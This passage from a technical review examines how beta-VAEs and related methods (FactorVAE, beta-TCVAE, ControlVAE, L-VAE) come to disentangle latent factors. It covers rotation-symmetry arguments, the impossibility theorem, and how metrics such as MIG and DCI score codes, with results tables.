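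This is promising, but the evidence is only pictures, without disentanglement scores. Burgess and colleagues also don't show a network trained at 25 nats from the start for comparison, so they don't measure the benefit of raising C gradually. The method doesn't remove the trade-off between rate and distortion, because the good reconstructions come at a high rate. But if units that separate the factors at a low rate keep doing so as the rate rises, the method could soften the trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction.

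### Penalising only the dependence between units

FactorVAE, the method of Kim and Mnih, leaves the KL weight at 1 and adds a penalty on total correlation alone:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) || p(z)) − gamma · KL(q(z) || ∏ q(z_j))

Computing the last term exactly would require a full pass through the dataset at every step. Kim and Mnih instead train a second network, a discriminator, to tell real codes from shuffled ones. They make the shuffled codes by permuting each unit's values separately across a batch of images, which removes any dependence between units. The better the discriminator tells the two apart, the larger the estimated total correlation. The estimate was consistently too low, but the true value still fell during training.

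"Disentangling by Factorising" scored disentanglement by holding one factor fixed, varying the rest and finding the latent unit that changed least. The score is high if that unit reliably identifies the fixed factor. On dSprites, with ten runs per setting, FactorVAE with gamma = 40 averaged about 0.82 and a beta-VAE with beta = 4 about 0.73, both with a reconstruction error of around 45. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of rendered scenes, the best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was only about 1.5% lower (3,515 against 3,570).

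These results suggest that part of the beta-VAE's loss of detail is avoidable. But a low total correlation doesn't guarantee disentanglement. If every unit but one collapses to the prior, the total correlation is zero, even if the remaining unit mixes several factors. Kim and Mnih therefore compared methods at equal reconstruction error. Even then, neither method reliably captured shape on dSprites.

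Chen and colleagues arrived at an equivalent objective independently. Their beta-TCVAE applies beta only to the total correlation:

E[log p(x|z)] − I(x;z) − beta · KL(q(z) || ∏ q(z_j)) − Σ KL(q(z_j) || p(z_j))

This is the FactorVAE objective with gamma = beta − 1, but Chen and colleagues compute the pooled distributions from each batch with a weighted formula, which requires no discriminator. They report that FactorVAE did worse than the beta-VAE on dSprites when the networks had fully connected layers, so FactorVAE's advantage over the beta-VAE depends on the architecture.

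Their disentanglement score, the mutual information gap (MIG), is the difference in information between the two units that carry the most information about a factor, divided by the factor's entropy. It is averaged over the factors and runs from 0 to 1. When beta was raised on dSprites and a set of synthetic faces, the beta-TCVAE had higher MIG scores than the beta-VAE and a smaller drop in the ordinary VAE objective, which combines reconstruction and rate. On chairs, the beta-TCVAE also learned two properties that the beta-VAE missed, the material and the rotation of swivel-chair legs. Chen and colleagues suggest that such subtle properties need more information in the code. However, about half of the beta-TCVAE runs could perform poorly.

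In one of their ablations, removing the penalty on I(x;z) entirely made no significant difference to performance. This bears on the disagreement with Mathieu and colleagues, because it suggests that total correlation is the useful part of the penalty, at least once it has its own weight. Kim and Mnih are more cautious about dropping the information penalty. They note that Makhzani and Frey, who dropped it in a related model, found it crucial to add noise to the encoder's inputs, which also limits information.

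### Steering the KL term to a set value

Shao, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *ControlVAE*, keep the beta-VAE objective but let a feedback controller adjust beta at every training step, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. The experimenter picks a target for the KL term. With e(t) for the target minus the current KL, the controller sets

beta(t) = K_p / (1 + exp(e(t))) − K_i · Σ e(j) + beta_min

where the sum runs over all steps so far. If the KL term is too high, e(t) is negative and beta rises. For disentanglement they used K_p = 0.01, K_i = 0.001 and beta_min = 1. The first term can therefore never change beta by more than 0.01, and the accumulated sum does almost all the work. A KL term that is one nat too high raises beta by about 0.001 per step.

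ControlVAE raised its KL target in stages from 0.5 nats, following Burgess and colleagues. On dSprites, averaged over five runs, its MIG was 0.563 with a final target of 16 nats and 0.543 with 18. FactorVAE with gamma = 10 also scored 0.563, and the method of Burgess and colleagues with a weight of 100 scored 0.514. ControlVAE also had a lower reconstruction error than the method of Burgess and colleagues.

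With the target of 18 nats, beta started high and settled at about 1.8. A network trained at a fixed beta of 1.8 has the same final objective, so the two would be equally good if both reached the optimum. Any advantage of ControlVAE over that network must come from the path taken during training. Shao and colleagues mainly compare ControlVAE with a network trained at a much larger beta, which doesn't test this. ControlVAE makes it easier to choose a point on the rate–distortion curve, but it doesn't change which points are possible.

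### Learning the weights

*L-VAE* treats the weights as parameters to train along with the network. It minimises

reconstruction loss / σ0² + KL / σ1² + σ0² + σ1²

Here σ0 and σ1 are single trainable numbers, unrelated to the encoder's sigma. The equivalent beta is σ0²/σ1². The last two terms stop the network from shrinking both weights toward zero. The learned betas were 1.39 on dSprites, 1.05 on MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robotic arm), 2.34 on Falcor3D (a rendered living room) and 0.95 on Isaac3D (a rendered kitchen).

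However, this loss has no term for disentanglement. For given values of the two losses, the best choice is σ0² = √(reconstruction loss) and σ1² = √KL, so beta tends towards the square root of their ratio. That ratio depends on how the code scales the reconstruction loss. For 64 by 64 images, averaging the squared error over pixels instead of summing it would multiply the equivalent beta in a summed loss by 64, if the underlying error and KL stayed the same. The method therefore removes the search over beta, but its result still depends on an arbitrary choice of scaling.

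The dSprites results, all from networks with five latent units, show how well the learned weights work. The FactorVAE score in the table applies Kim and Mnih's measure to every method.

| Method | Beta | Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | FactorVAE score | MIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary VAE | 1 | 12.46 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Beta-VAE at L-VAE's learned value | 1.39 | 18.13 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
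| L-VAE | 1.39 (learned) | 21.14 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Beta-VAE | 2 | 25.04 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| ControlVAE | Varies | 28.00 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

L-VAE improved modestly on the beta-VAE at beta = 2, matching its MIG with a lower reconstruction loss. Otherwise, MIG rises with reconstruction loss across these five networks, as expected if the methods mostly move along the same trade-off. Two other methods in the comparison reconstructed worse than ControlVAE and didn't have a higher MIG. ControlVAE's reconstruction advantage over the beta-VAE disappears when beta is only 2.

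It isn't clear that learning the weights during training helps beyond finding a reasonable beta. On dSprites, L-VAE had a higher MIG than a beta-VAE with beta fixed at the learned value, but worse reconstruction. On Falcor3D, the fixed-beta model had the higher MIG, 0.12 against 0.05, with almost the same reconstruction loss. On Isaac3D, L-VAE had the higher MIG, 0.17 against 0.07.

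## Why active units sometimes line up with single factors

Switching off surplus units doesn't determine what the remaining ones encode. In the white-spot example, a code with one coordinate per unit is disentangled, but an entangled code that uses the coordinates' sum and difference locates the spot just as well. Beta-VAEs sometimes learn disentangled codes even though their objective doesn't include the generative factors.

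### The rotation argument

Suppose a network has two active units, z1 and z2, and we rotate its code by 45 degrees:

z1′ = (z1 − z2)/√2 and z2′ = (z1 + z2)/√2

If z1 and z2 are independent standard normal variables, so are the rotated variables z1′ and z2′. The prior's density depends only on z1² + z2², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. The decoder can undo the rotation before generating the image, so the reconstructions stay the same. The KL term also stays the same if the posterior rotates along with the code.

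Rolínek and colleagues proved this invariance for the ordinary VAE objective. Mathieu and colleagues proved it for any beta and concluded that the objective alone does not favor the true factors over an arbitrary rotation of them.

However, the condition about the posterior fails in most VAEs, because a diagonal posterior can't have correlated noise. In the linear example at beta = 1, the units for the directions with variances 10 and 1 have posterior variances of 0.02 and 0.2. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit should have a posterior variance of 0.11, and the noise in the two units should have a correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude. The best diagonal posterior instead gives both units a variance of 0.036, which makes the code more precise than it needs to be and lowers the objective by 0.55.

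For a 45-degree rotation in the linear model, this loss in nats is ln(A/G), where A and G are the arithmetic and geometric means of the two units' precisions (1/sigma²).

| Precisions of the two units before rotation | Loss from rotating by 45 degrees (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 0 |
| 50 and 25 | 0.06 |
| 50 and 5 | 0.55 |
| 50 and 1 (second unit inactive) | 1.28 |

The last row is the loss found earlier for splitting one direction across two units. So the restriction that prunes surplus units also fixes the axes of the active ones, but only weakly when the units have similar precisions.

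The symmetry is already broken at beta = 1, where the aligned code is the best one. While both units stay active, a higher beta divides their precisions by the same factor, so the aligned code's advantage stays at 0.55 nats. The objective multiplies this advantage by beta, so at beta = 4 it counts as 2.2.

### Why noise makes the decoder's columns perpendicular

Rolínek and colleagues extended this idea to nonlinear decoders. Their argument uses the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per latent unit. Each column lists how much each pixel changes when that unit changes slightly. If the columns are orthogonal (perpendicular), small changes in different units change the image in unrelated directions.

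They assume the polarised regime, in which the KL term depends on the noise only through the sum of −ln sigma² over the active units. This sum acts as a budget for precision. They hold it fixed, along with the reconstructions from the noise-free means, and ask how to minimise the extra error that the noise causes. If the decoder is roughly linear over the width of the noise, that error is

Σ (length of column j)² · sigma_j²

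For a fixed budget, the error is smallest when every term in the sum is equal, so a unit with a large effect on the image gets less noise. The remaining error then depends only on the product of the column lengths.

In one example, a decoder has two units and three outputs. Its columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3. The smallest possible noise error is 2 · √(50 · 3), or 24.5, times the product of the two sigmas. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and more than doubles the smallest error, to 52.4 times the same product. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, and a rotation that made them perpendicular would lower the original figure slightly, from 24.5 to 23.2.

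This follows from geometry, because two columns of the Jacobian span a parallelogram whose area doesn't change when the code is rotated. The product of the columns' lengths is at least as large as this area, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular. Rolínek and colleagues prove more generally that at every global minimum of their problem, the Jacobian has orthogonal columns at every image, and that there are no other local minima in which training could get stuck.

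Their problem is easier than real training, though, because it lets the code rotate separately around each image. A real network has one decoder for all images and may not be able to make its columns perpendicular everywhere. So although their problem has no bad local minima, training the network's weights might still have them.

### Experiments with diagonal and full posteriors

If the diagonal posterior causes the alignment, a VAE whose encoder can also output correlations should lose it. Rolínek and colleagues trained such VAEs and measured how far each decoder's local axes were from the latent axes, with 0 meaning perfect alignment. The table shows this distance, with a disentanglement score in brackets where available. The score resembles the MIG, but measures how well each unit predicts a factor.

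| Dataset | Diagonal posterior | Full posterior | Ordinary autoencoder | Random decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square embedded linearly in three dimensions | 0.00 (0.99) | 0.34 (0.71) | 0.33 (0.71) | 0.79 |
| Square embedded nonlinearly in six dimensions | 0.18 (0.73) | 0.55 (0.42) | 0.54 (0.59) | 0.89 |
| dSprites | 0.76 (0.33) | 1.73 (0.12) | 1.62 (0.09) | 1.86 |
| MNIST | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.83 | 2.11 |

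On dSprites, the diagonal network used beta = 4. With a full posterior, the alignment was little better than a random decoder's, and the disentanglement score was close to that of an autoencoder with no KL term. This is good evidence that the diagonal posterior matters. An ordinary VAE with a diagonal posterior fell between these two networks, with a distance of 1.08 and a disentanglement score of 0.21.

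The effect is much weaker on MNIST, where the diagonal VAE's alignment (at beta = 1) was still closer to a random decoder's than to perfect alignment. Across repeated dSprites runs at beta = 4, better alignment correlated with better disentanglement. These runs trained for 10, 30 or 50 epochs, so training time may explain some of this correlation.

### Perpendicular directions are not always the human ones

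Perpendicular decoder columns do not fix the rotation of the code when two factors have equal variance. Rolínek and colleagues showed this by training linear beta-VAEs on points drawn uniformly from a square and embedded linearly in three dimensions. A square has the same variance in every direction, so every rotation of the code gives perpendicular decoder columns of equal length. Different runs produced codes at arbitrary angles, and the disentanglement score averaged 0.51. The score rose to 0.76 when one side was 1.2 times as long as the other, and to 0.98 when it was 1.5 times as long. The researchers conclude that a beta-VAE, like principal component analysis (PCA), separates factors by their variance rather than by their statistical independence.

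A nonlinear decoder can sometimes separate factors of equal variance. Suppose a spot's two coordinates are each spread evenly over the canvas. To turn normally distributed units into evenly spread positions, the decoder must be very sensitive to each unit near the middle of its range and much less sensitive near the ends. If each coordinate has its own unit, the Jacobian's columns are perpendicular everywhere. After a 45-degree rotation of the latent space, they are perpendicular only where the decoder was equally sensitive to the two original units. Applying the formula above at each point gives an average increase in loss of about 0.3 nats per image, if the posteriors are narrow. This may be one reason networks often separate horizontal from vertical position on dSprites.

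Other factors don't have perpendicular effects. In a set of faces, widening the mouth and raising its corners may change many of the same pixels in the same way. A decoder with orthogonal columns then can't give each of these properties its own unit.

The argument above doesn't fully determine which perpendicular directions the network will use. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, acknowledge this gap in the earlier paper and close it for linear networks. They show that if the reconstructed data is held fixed and each active unit must have a variance of 1, the directions that minimise the noise error are exactly the principal directions.

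In the example with variances of 10 and 1, units that follow the two principal directions need decoder columns with squared lengths of 10 and 1, whose product is 10. The two perpendicular directions halfway between them each have a variance of 5.5, so the product is 30.25. Columns with the larger product amplify the noise more, and compensating for this takes another 0.55 nats of precision, the same loss as in the rotation table. This is why each active unit in the linear model encodes one principal direction. For nonlinear networks, Zietlow and colleagues offer the result as intuition rather than proof.

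### A unique code need not be the right one

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, ask when the best code is unique. They show that a diagonal normal posterior stays diagonal under any rotation if all its variances are equal. If the variances all differ, only rotations that reorder the units or flip their signs keep it diagonal. Under some further conditions, any other rotation of the best solution has a strictly lower objective, and the proof doesn't require a linear decoder.

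They tested this on two-dimensional data made by mixing two normal variables, applying a nonlinear function and adding a little noise. With a diagonal posterior, runs with better objective values converged on one angle between the learned units and the true variables. That angle need not be zero, because in the linear version the best code follows the principal directions, which differ from the true variables' directions unless the mixing keeps those perpendicular.

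Kumar and Poole also derive an approximate formula for the best posterior. Write J for the Jacobian and Jᵀ for its transpose. With normal pixel noise of variance s²,

inverse posterior covariance = I + JᵀJ / (beta · s²)

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of JᵀJ off the diagonal measure the overlap between columns, so they are zero when the columns are orthogonal. A posterior restricted to a diagonal covariance therefore pushes the decoder towards orthogonal columns. To check this, they trained networks on MNIST whose posteriors allowed correlations only within groups of two or three units. In many cases JᵀJ had a similar block pattern, so changing which correlations the encoder could express changed the decoder in the predicted way.

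They object that Mathieu and colleagues overlook the diagonal posterior. The objection is partly fair. Mathieu and colleagues do say that a diagonal posterior can indirectly encourage disentanglement. But their invariance theorem allows any posterior covariance, and they conclude that beta only controls overlap, even with independent normal posteriors. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the loss in the rotation table.

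The experiments in that paper suggest a different conclusion from those of Rolínek and colleagues. Mathieu and colleagues trained 100 networks per setting on dSprites and saw no gain in disentanglement from raising beta with the standard normal prior. They got better disentanglement scores at the same reconstruction error by giving the units different prior variances. Replacing the normal prior with the heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution also improved the scores, but made reconstructions slightly worse.

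A t-distributed prior changes under rotation, so its benefit fits their argument. The benefit of unequal normal variances is more puzzling. If a unit has a prior variance of 4, the encoder can double the unit's mean and standard deviation and the decoder can halve the value it receives, which gives the same reconstruction and the same KL as a prior variance of 1. The best achievable objective therefore doesn't change, so the improvement probably came from the path training took.

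### Two accounts of nonlinear decoders

The arguments so far rely on the decoder being linear within the spread of each posterior. Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024), in *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, consider this too restrictive. They model the decoder near each image as a matrix followed by a nonlinear function, and prove that minimising the noise error makes the matrix's columns orthogonal. The changes that the latent units produce in the image, after the nonlinear function, need not be orthogonal.

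Their local model had a lower error than a linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons across three kinds of VAE and four datasets. Most of the improvements were modest, such as an error of 0.78 instead of 0.84 for a beta-VAE on dSprites. A model with an added nonlinearity should usually fit at least as well, so these results are only weak evidence for their explanation of disentanglement.

They also try to prove that orthogonality leads to disentanglement. They show that orthogonal columns allow a lower KL term, and that a lower KL term brings the codes of similar images closer together. But to extend this to generative factors, they rely on the factors being closely linked to the axes of greatest variance. They support that link with experiments and describe the precise alignment of the code as an open question.

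Allen starts from a formal definition of disentanglement. On this definition, the probability density of the decoder's noise-free outputs must split into independent one-dimensional densities, each controlled by one latent unit. Allen proves that this happens exactly when the decoder meets two conditions:

- The columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal.
- The length of each column depends only on its own unit, so changing one unit doesn't alter how strongly another affects the image.

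Allen then shows when a VAE would recover the true factors. The true generator and the learned decoder must both meet the two conditions and produce the same density, and a technical condition must rule out ties like the one between the equal sides of the square. If the true factors are also normally distributed, the latent units match them apart from order and sign.

Even dSprites doesn't satisfy these conditions. Rotating a large square changes more pixels than rotating a small one, so the length of the column for rotation depends on size. The true factors of dSprites therefore don't count as disentangled under Allen's definition, although the usual scores test for them.

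The definition also changes which factors count as the true ones. Suppose images depend linearly on normally distributed factors whose effects aren't perpendicular. The images have the same distribution as if they came from independent factors along the principal directions. Allen counts those as the true independent components, but a model that finds them has failed if the goal was to recover the original factors.

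A diagonal posterior also doesn't fully enforce the two conditions. For a VAE with Gaussian pixel noise, Allen replaces Kumar and Poole's approximation with an exact identity, the one given earlier for a single unit. It contains the average of JᵀJ over the posterior minus a correction for the decoder's curvature, and a diagonal posterior forces only this difference to be diagonal. The average can be diagonal even if the columns of J overlap at particular points, and the correction can cancel overlap that remains in the average. Allen suggests that this may be why disentanglement is so inconsistent in practice.

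The identity also suggests that a higher beta extends the pressure towards orthogonal columns over more of the latent space, because it widens the posteriors. Wider posteriors also overlap more between images. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, with ten latent units and five runs per setting, disentanglement and orthogonality both tended to rise with beta when the posterior was diagonal, but neither showed a clear trend with a full posterior.

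### The impossibility theorem

All these explanations depend on particular properties of the model and the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that some such dependence is unavoidable.

Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with these two properties:

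- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, changing any one component of z changes every component of f(z).

If the factors are independent standard normal variables, a rotation can mix all of them without changing their joint distribution. The theorem also covers distributions that aren't symmetric under rotation. For example, we can convert two independent uniform factors to standard normal variables, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert the results back to uniform variables.

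Suppose one person generates images from z and another generates them from f(z), using a generator that first undoes f. Both produce the same distribution of images, but the factors in f(z) are completely entangled with those in z. A learning method that uses only the images, however many there are, must give the same answer for both datasets, so it has to be wrong about at least one.

The theorem therefore rules out a method that recovers the factors of every possible dataset from unlabelled images alone. Locatello and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out success on particular datasets. To succeed, the model needs a built-in bias towards some codes over others, and the favoured codes must match the factors of interest in the data. The diagonal posterior supplies the bias. Whether the favoured codes match the factors depends on how the images were made and which factors the researchers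 want to recover.

Kumar and Poole reply that equivalent generators need not have equal VAE objectives, because the encoder's noise affects them differently, and Mathieu and colleagues make the same point. They are right, and this explains how VAE training can favor one code over others that fit the images equally well. But it doesn't weaken the theorem, since training would favor the same code whichever of the equivalent generators had produced the images.

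In practice, training does not always give the same result. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Kumar and Poole's uniqueness result applies only to the best solution, which a given run may not reach.

### Breaking the match between model and data

If success depends on a match between the model's preference and the data, a small change to the images might destroy it. Zietlow and colleagues tested this on dSprites and 3D Shapes. They trained several beta-VAEs on each dataset and picked the most and the least disentangled. Then they trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, based only on the image's true factors. The training favored patterns that made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled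 one.

No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes, and the factors stayed the same. The control used random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives average MIG scores over ten runs.

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Noisy | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
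| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, the designed patterns lowered the beta-VAE's score from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of an ordinary autoencoder, while random noise did no harm. The dSprites results are less clear, because noise alone also lowered the scores of the beta-VAE and FactorVAE, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the designed patterns did.

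Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which isn't a VAE and learns from the order of images in a sequence, was unaffected, so the factors could still be recovered from the altered images. SlowVAE also uses sequences, but its score fell, which suggests it still relied on the same match as the other VAEs.

Changing beta didn't solve the problem. On 3D Shapes, a much stronger penalty partly restored the score, but only once networks began to have fewer active units than factors. Zietlow and colleagues discarded those runs because such networks can't recover every factor.

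The patterns were designed to cause this problem, so they don't show that ordinary photographs have it too. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data reliably have the helpful structure found in these benchmarks. Michlo (2022), in *Disentanglement using Vaes resembles distance learning and requires overlapping data*, also emphasizes the data, and identifies their interaction with the reconstruction term, rather than the KL term, as the main contributor to disentanglement.

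### Guarantees from extra information

Another way around the impossibility theorem is to give the network extra information along with the images. The iVAE of Khemakhem and colleagues, for instance, is also given an observed variable, such as a time index, and its prior depends on that variable. Under suitable conditions, this makes the factors identifiable.

In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) use knowledge of which experiment produced each measurement. Suppose an object has an unknown mass m and charge q. One experiment measures the gravitational force on it, which depends only on m. Another measures the force in a fixed electric field, which depends only on q. The experiments can be run separately or together.

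They call a representation minimal if each experiment uses a subset of the units, those units and the experiment's outcome determine each other, and no unit is redundant. The code (m, q) is minimal, but (m, m + q) isn't, because predicting the electric force would take two units for a one-dimensional outcome. Their theorem states that if a representation is minimal and the set of possible codes has a suitable shape, the units shared by several experiments can't mix with the rest. Mass is the only property common to "gravity alone" and "both together", so it gets its own unit, and the same reasoning applies to charge.

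The guarantee depends on which experiments are available. Without the electric measurement on its own, (m, m + q) becomes minimal and only the mass is guaranteed its own unit. Two properties that every experiment uses together can remain mixed. The theorem also recovers each property only up to a change of scale or shape, so (m², 2q) is as acceptable as (m, q).

To learn such codes, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues modify the VAE so that one encoder computes the means from the observation and another computes the variances from the choice of experiment. The decoder predicts the outcome from the code and the choice of experiment. If a unit isn't needed to predict an experiment's outcome, the KL term pushes its variance to 1, so the unit becomes inactive for that experiment and stays active for others. These are mixed units, as defined earlier, and here their pattern of activity shows which experiments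 depend on which properties.

The theorem covers only exactly minimal representations. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues argue informally that training should approach one, because the KL term penalises every unit that an experiment uses. They support this argument with tests on artificial data, particle trajectories and small quantum systems, and report that their model separates factors where standard VAEs fail.

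## Whether a higher beta gives more disentangled units

Raising beta above 1 often improves disentanglement scores, but only up to a point, and the random seed can affect these scores as much as beta does. The scores are also based on different definitions of disentanglement, so only some fall when one unit carries several factors. This difference matters most at high beta, where few units stay active.

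### Scoring a code when the factors are known

Higgins and colleagues score a code by how easily a simple classifier can tell which factor a set of image pairs has in common:

1. Pick one of the K generative factors at random.
2. Generate L pairs of images. The two images in a pair share the value of the chosen factor, and all the other factors vary at random.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between their posterior means, unit by unit.
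4. Average the differences over the L pairs, which gives one number per unit.
5. Train a linear classifier to name the chosen factor from these numbers.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on new batches. If one unit encodes only size, its average difference is near zero whenever the pairs share a size, so the classifier's task is easy.

The mutual information gap (MIG), introduced earlier, needs no classifier. With H(v_k) for the entropy of factor k, and z_(1) and z_(2) for the two units most informative about it, the formula is

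MIG = (1/K) · Σ [I(z_(1); v_k) − I(z_(2); v_k)] / H(v_k)

DCI, which Eastwood and Williams proposed, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Rossi (2025), in *Latent Space Interpretability for Autoencoders in Financial Crime Detection*, sets out the calculation. For each factor, one trains a model to predict it from the code and records R_ij, the extent to which the prediction of factor i relies on unit j. Dividing each unit's entries by their sum gives shares P_ij, and the disentanglement of unit j is

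D_j = 1 + Σ P_ij · log_K P_ij

where the sum runs over the factors. This is 1 if the unit helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is an average over units, weighted by how much the predictions rely on each. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction, to each factor's shares across the units, with the number of units as the base of the logarithm. It is 1 if a single unit carries the factor. Informativeness is the prediction error.

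A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose there are two independent factors, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two codes with three units each. In the duplicated code, units 1 and 2 both equal a, and unit 3 equals b. In the overloaded code, unit 1 equals 2a + b, and the other two units are inactive. The overloaded unit takes a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each combination of a and b, so it identifies both factors exactly.

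| Code | Classifier accuracy | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicated | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Overloaded | About 99% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

MIG gives the overloaded code a perfect score because no second unit carries information about either factor. DCI disentanglement gives it zero. The classifier also scores it highly. Unit 1 differs by 0.5 on average when the pairs share a and by 1 when they share b, so with 64 pairs per batch, a threshold on the average difference almost always identifies the shared factor.

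MIG and DCI can disagree in the same way on trained networks. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) compares two networks trained on 3D Shapes whose traversals look about equally disentangled. One, a FactorVAE, scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement. The other, a DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between units, scored lower on MIG (0.33) but higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94).

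Inactive units also complicate the scoring. Kim and Mnih's measure uses the unit that varies least, so *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* first discards units with a variance below 0.05. For MIG, the paper sorts each unit's posterior means into 20 bins, which ignores their scale. An inactive unit's means may still vary slightly with a factor, and this could then count as information and narrow the gap that MIG measures.

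### An optimum between too little pressure and too much

Higgins and colleagues applied their classifier score to dSprites. They used four factors (horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation), so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Representation | Score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| True factors | 100 |
| DC-IGN, a related network trained with some factor labels | 99.3 |
| Beta-VAE, beta = 4 | 99.2 |
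| First ten principal components (PCA) | 84.9 |
| InfoGAN, a generative adversarial network | 73.5 |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6 |
| Raw pixels | 45.8 |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1 |
| Independent component analysis | 42.0 |

The gap between beta = 1 and beta = 4 is very large, but the near-perfect score overstates how well the code separates the factors. The beta-VAE used two units for rotation, which the score doesn't penalise, and had no unit for shape, which the score leaves out. PCA also did much better than the ordinary VAE. When Higgins and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the value of each factor, including shape, average accuracy was 43.0% for the beta-VAE, 41.3% for PCA and 21.8% for the ordinary VAE. PCA was more accurate than the beta-VAE on position and much less accurate on rotation.

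The small error margins (±0.1 points for the beta-VAE) also call for caution. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each network, scored each three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores. They did this because a few runs had diverged, but it would also hide ordinary bad runs.

They then varied beta and the code size together, with codes of up to about 200 units. For any code size, the disentanglement score rose and then fell as beta increased. At low beta, the code had so much capacity that nothing pushed the network to organise it efficiently. At very high beta, the capacity was too small to represent the factors separately. The score also fell when they thinned out the dataset so that neighbouring positions, sizes and angles were further apart, and retuning the network didn't restore it.

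They also report that codes with more latent units need a higher beta. Their evidence is a positive correlation between the number of latent units and the best normalised beta, but normalising beta involves multiplying it by the number of latent units. If the best beta were 4 at every code size, the best normalised beta would still rise twentyfold between 10 and 200 units. At least part of the correlation could therefore come from the normalisation.

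In a master's thesis, Rossi found the opposite pattern. Rossi trained beta-VAEs on a bank's records of business accounts, with 20 features at 2,555 points over a year. The codes had 25, 50, 75 or 100 units, and beta was 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The reconstruction error is summed over 51,100 inputs, so these betas are less extreme than they look. The known "factors" were 16 yearly averages, such as account balance and cash withdrawals.

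DCI disentanglement rose slightly from low to intermediate beta and then clearly fell. Completeness rose more and peaked at a higher beta. Both peaked at a lower beta in the larger codes, and with 25 units completeness was still rising at beta = 10,000. The steps in beta are tenfold, so the locations of the peaks are approximate. The 16 averages overlap in content, so a unit that tracks one of them will appear to track others, which lowers the disentanglement score at every beta.

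### Why theory doesn't predict a steady improvement

Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, prove that for any architecture, a higher beta can never raise the KL term or improve the reconstruction term if training finds the best solution. Suppose the best network at the higher beta had a larger KL term than the best network at the lower beta. At the higher beta, it scores at least as well as the other network despite the penalty on its extra KL. That penalty is smaller at the lower beta, so it would score better there, which contradicts the assumption that the other network was best at the lower beta.

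A higher beta does not guarantee more disentangled units. Sikka and colleagues define disentanglement as recovering statistically independent sources, and they point out that this conflicts with how a beta-VAE encodes each image. The encoder models the units as independent given the image, and a higher beta strengthens the pull towards the prior, under which they are also independent. But sources that are independent across the dataset usually become dependent once the image is known. For example, if all we know from an image is that two brightness values add up to about 3, a higher value for one implies a lower value for the other.

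Their worked example has two sources that combine linearly into 128 pixels, plus noise. Under the exact posterior, which their formula gives, the two sources have a correlation of −0.96, which a diagonal posterior can't express. They measured inference error as the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the exact posterior over the true sources. When they solved the model numerically, this error was lowest at a finite beta. They found the same pattern across 100 random initialisations of deep networks trained on artificial images, each a random mixture of ten MNIST digits plus noise.

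For a fixed decoder, beta = 1 always gives the best inference. The log-likelihood then doesn't depend on beta, so the encoder's error is smallest where the ordinary VAE objective is highest. Any benefit from another beta must therefore come from its effect on the decoder.

Inference error does not measure disentanglement, though, and the worked example shows why this matters. The two directions in which the sources move the pixels have variances of 66.25 and 1.25, with a noise variance of 1. By the linear threshold rule, one of the two units switches off at beta = 1.25. Above that value, the remaining unit represents the sum of the two sources, and no unit represents their difference.

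### How much depends on the random seed

Most early comparisons used few runs. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks, covering six methods, six regularisation strengths per method, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. Besides the beta-VAE, the methods included FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and the rising-capacity method of Burgess and colleagues. Locatello and colleagues gave every network ten latent units and the same convolutional architecture, and scored each one on six measures.

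The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength (beta, in a beta-VAE) together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A good run with a poor setting often scored higher than a poor run with a good setting, and no rule for choosing the strength worked across datasets and measures.

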